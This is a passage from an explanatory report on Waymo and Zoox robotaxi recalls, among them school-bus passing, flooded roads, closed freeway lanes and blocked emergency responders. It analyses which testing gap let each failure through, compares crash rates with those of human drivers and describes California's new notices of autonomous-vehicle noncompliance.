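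A failure can get past testing in four ways: no scenario contained the situation, no rule covered it, the oracle didn't flag the bad run, or the simulator didn't reproduce the cause. The recall reports describe defects and remedies but don't list the scenarios the company ran beforehand, so matching a failure to one of these gaps is mostly inference.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red signals on and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software. An older feature made the car move on if it was holding up a "priority vehicle", such as a bus. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to classify the car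 as being in the bus's way.

In October, Waymo found that its cars were prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. It validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, with the Austin school district counting five in November and another on 1 December, CBT News reported. Every affected car had the fix by the time of the December violation. Waymo still said that month that it believed its fixes were sufficient, and it declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

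A later case had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. The November fix may have worked as intended here, because the car stayed stopped until the assistant gave it wrong information. To catch this failure, testers would have to treat the assistant's answer like a user's command and run a branch in which that answer is wrong.

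In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, although schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

### Flooded roads

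On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A driver or an ADS can lose control of a car in deep water.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped operating at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but didn't change how a car responded to water. About a month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further cases of cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). An ODD restriction works only if the company can predict where the water will be, so the car still needs to respond safely when the prediction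 is wrong.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and on 18 May seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to the automated driving system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

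Waymo paused freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo's next recall report described eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and noted that the latest incidents followed corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

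Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere and recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company was still working on a software remedy when it announced the recall. This is the clearest case of a failure that recurred after a fix, but Waymo attributed the new incidents only to "unusual circumstances", so it isn't clear whether they had the same causes as those in May.

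Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also needed more than one update to fix a fault. Its vehicles unnecessarily crossed lane lines near intersections 62 times between August and December 2025. The first update, on 7 November, addressed only some of these crossings because they had several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles and sudden route changes. A second update on 19 December completed the recall of 332 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

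### An officer out of sight and a fire behind smoke

Waymo's other recall in November 2026 also covered 4,488 vehicles. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

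The case shows how much depends on the wording of a formal specification. A tester might require that a stopped car not move off while it can see an officer signalling it to stop. With N for the next time step, the rule is

G((stop signal visible ∧ v < 0.5) → N(v < 0.5))

This formula passes the run, because the signal was no longer visible when the car moved off. The legal duty lasts until the officer releases the car, which calls for the "until" operator:

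G((stop signal visible ∧ v < 0.5) → ((v < 0.5) U go signal))

The second formula fails the run.

Zoox issued a recall after an empty vehicle drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and no cones marked it off. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox found no other event of this kind, and on 15 July it updated all 105 vehicles to improve how they detect and respond to smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

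### Blocked responders and dark traffic lights

A week before Zoox announced the recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The letter does not name any company or give the number of incidents or vehicles. NHTSA called on developers to fix the problem and said it would meet with them by the end of the month.

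Officials in Austin reported that a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*).

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). The article doesn't report how many cars stalled or what Waymo changed in its software. Drivers in California must stop at a dead signal and may go when it is safe, so the first stop was correct, and the harm came from blocking the intersections afterwards.

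A test with one car could easily miss this failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. One car at one dark signal gets its answer in 30 seconds. If a blackout produces 100 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits 15 minutes, even though each car behaves just as it did in the test.

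California's new rules respond to both problems. Companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and their vehicles must leave an area within two minutes when those officials order it cleared.

### Which gap let each failure through

| Failure | Gap that fits best | What the public documents don't show |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | No scenario in which the car thinks it is blocking the stopped bus | Whether Waymo reran its school-bus tests on the August release |
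| School bus, 12 January 2026 | No scenario with a wrong answer from a remote assistant | Whether other later violations had the same cause |
| Flooded roads | No rule that required stopping, or an oracle that accepted slowing down | Whether the tests included floods on faster roads |
| Closed freeway lanes | Unrealistic simulated closures for the recognition failures, or a wrong ranking of rules for the others | Which cause applied to which event |
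| Officer out of sight | A rule that lapses when the officer is hidden, or no scenario with a blocked view | How Waymo formulated the rule |
| Fire behind smoke | A simulator that didn't reproduce the effect of smoke on the sensors, or no scenario without cones | What smoke Zoox had simulated |
| Blocked responders | An oracle that didn't count delay as harm | The details of most cases |
| Blackout | No scenario with many cars asking for help at once | How many cars and remote staff were involved |

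Developers may have thought of a general situation even if their tests missed a specific scenario. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that when Waymo launched its freeway service, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, named construction and police activity as things that can differ on freeways. Zoox's update improved an existing ability to detect smoke. Both situations could have been on a coverage list and counted as tested. In the same month as the freeway launch, Waymo's co-chief executive called the first reported school-bus violation an "edge case". In its letter, NHTSA rejects that description for emergency scenes, saying they are not rare.

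A company could find the gap in most of these cases by recreating the event in its simulator with the software version that failed:

1. If the simulated car behaves properly, the simulator didn't reproduce the cause.
2. If the car misbehaves and the oracle passes the run, the rule or the oracle is at fault.
3. If the oracle fails the run, the scenario was missing from the tests, or the company released the software despite the failure.

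Publishing the answer with each recall would help other developers check their own tests for the same gap.

### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that their crash rate was 68% lower (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Crash counts for autonomous vehicles and human drivers were hard to compare because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers took the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes. They kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver, over about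 50 million miles.

The autonomous vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. That is a reduction of about 68%, but with only 64 crashes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

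Abrupt braking doesn't seem to have cancelled out the benefit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

The figures for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police, so the true difference may be larger. But the study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the average American death rate, human drivers would have caused about half a death over the same distance.

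The data also end in December 2024, before the faulty school-bus release and the public freeway service. But more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 by 19 November, but that count isn't adjusted for mileage and may mostly reflect how much more Waymo drives than its competitors.

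### How fewer crashes and repeated violations fit together

Crash rates leave out most violations, because most hurt nobody. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and illegally passes 1,000 stopped school buses, and one pass in 1,000 hits a child (again, invented figures). The fleet would hit one child a year, but this would add only 0.01 crashes per million miles to a rate of 1.28, a change too small to notice.

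The average risk can fall while the risk rises for particular people, such as children getting off a bus or road workers behind cones. Preventing rear-end collisions elsewhere doesn't justify a company's exposing these people to more danger.

An automated driving system doesn't get drunk or drowsy, which prevents many ordinary crashes, but it can misread a situation that most people would understand. Its mistakes also recur across cars because they all run the same software. For example, seven Waymo cars entered closed Bay Area lanes on one day.

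These failures don't prove that Waymo's vehicles break more rules per mile than human drivers do. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the rates.

Harm can also occur without a clear violation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to the opening summary of an NHTSA investigation (2026). Waymo says the car braked hard before the impact. A reference driver model could help show whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly near children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars.

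### California's notices of noncompliance

Police records could supply the missing figures on violations, but until recently California officers had no way to cite a car without a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a **notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance** for an alleged traffic violation they observe.

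A manufacturer that receives a notice of noncompliance from an officer must pass it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed to endanger someone. A company that doesn't may lose its permit, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV reviews the incident and can restrict where, when and how fast a fleet drives if the manufacturer can't fix the problem. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

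The notices are still an incomplete measure of violations. Each one records an officer's allegation, and most violations happen when no officer is watching. Nobody knows what share officers see, and that share changes with policing, so twice as many notices could mean more violations, more driving or more police attention. Cameras on school buses miss far fewer violations, which may be one reason Austin's school district could document so many cases.

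Companies must also report the miles they drive, which lets the California DMV calculate notices per mile and account for fleet growth. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers would be harder, because officers may not stop autonomous vehicles and human drivers equally often. The DMV lists vehicle immobilisations among the new reporting data. Those reports would include vehicles immobilised in another blackout like San Francisco's, even if no officer issued a notice.
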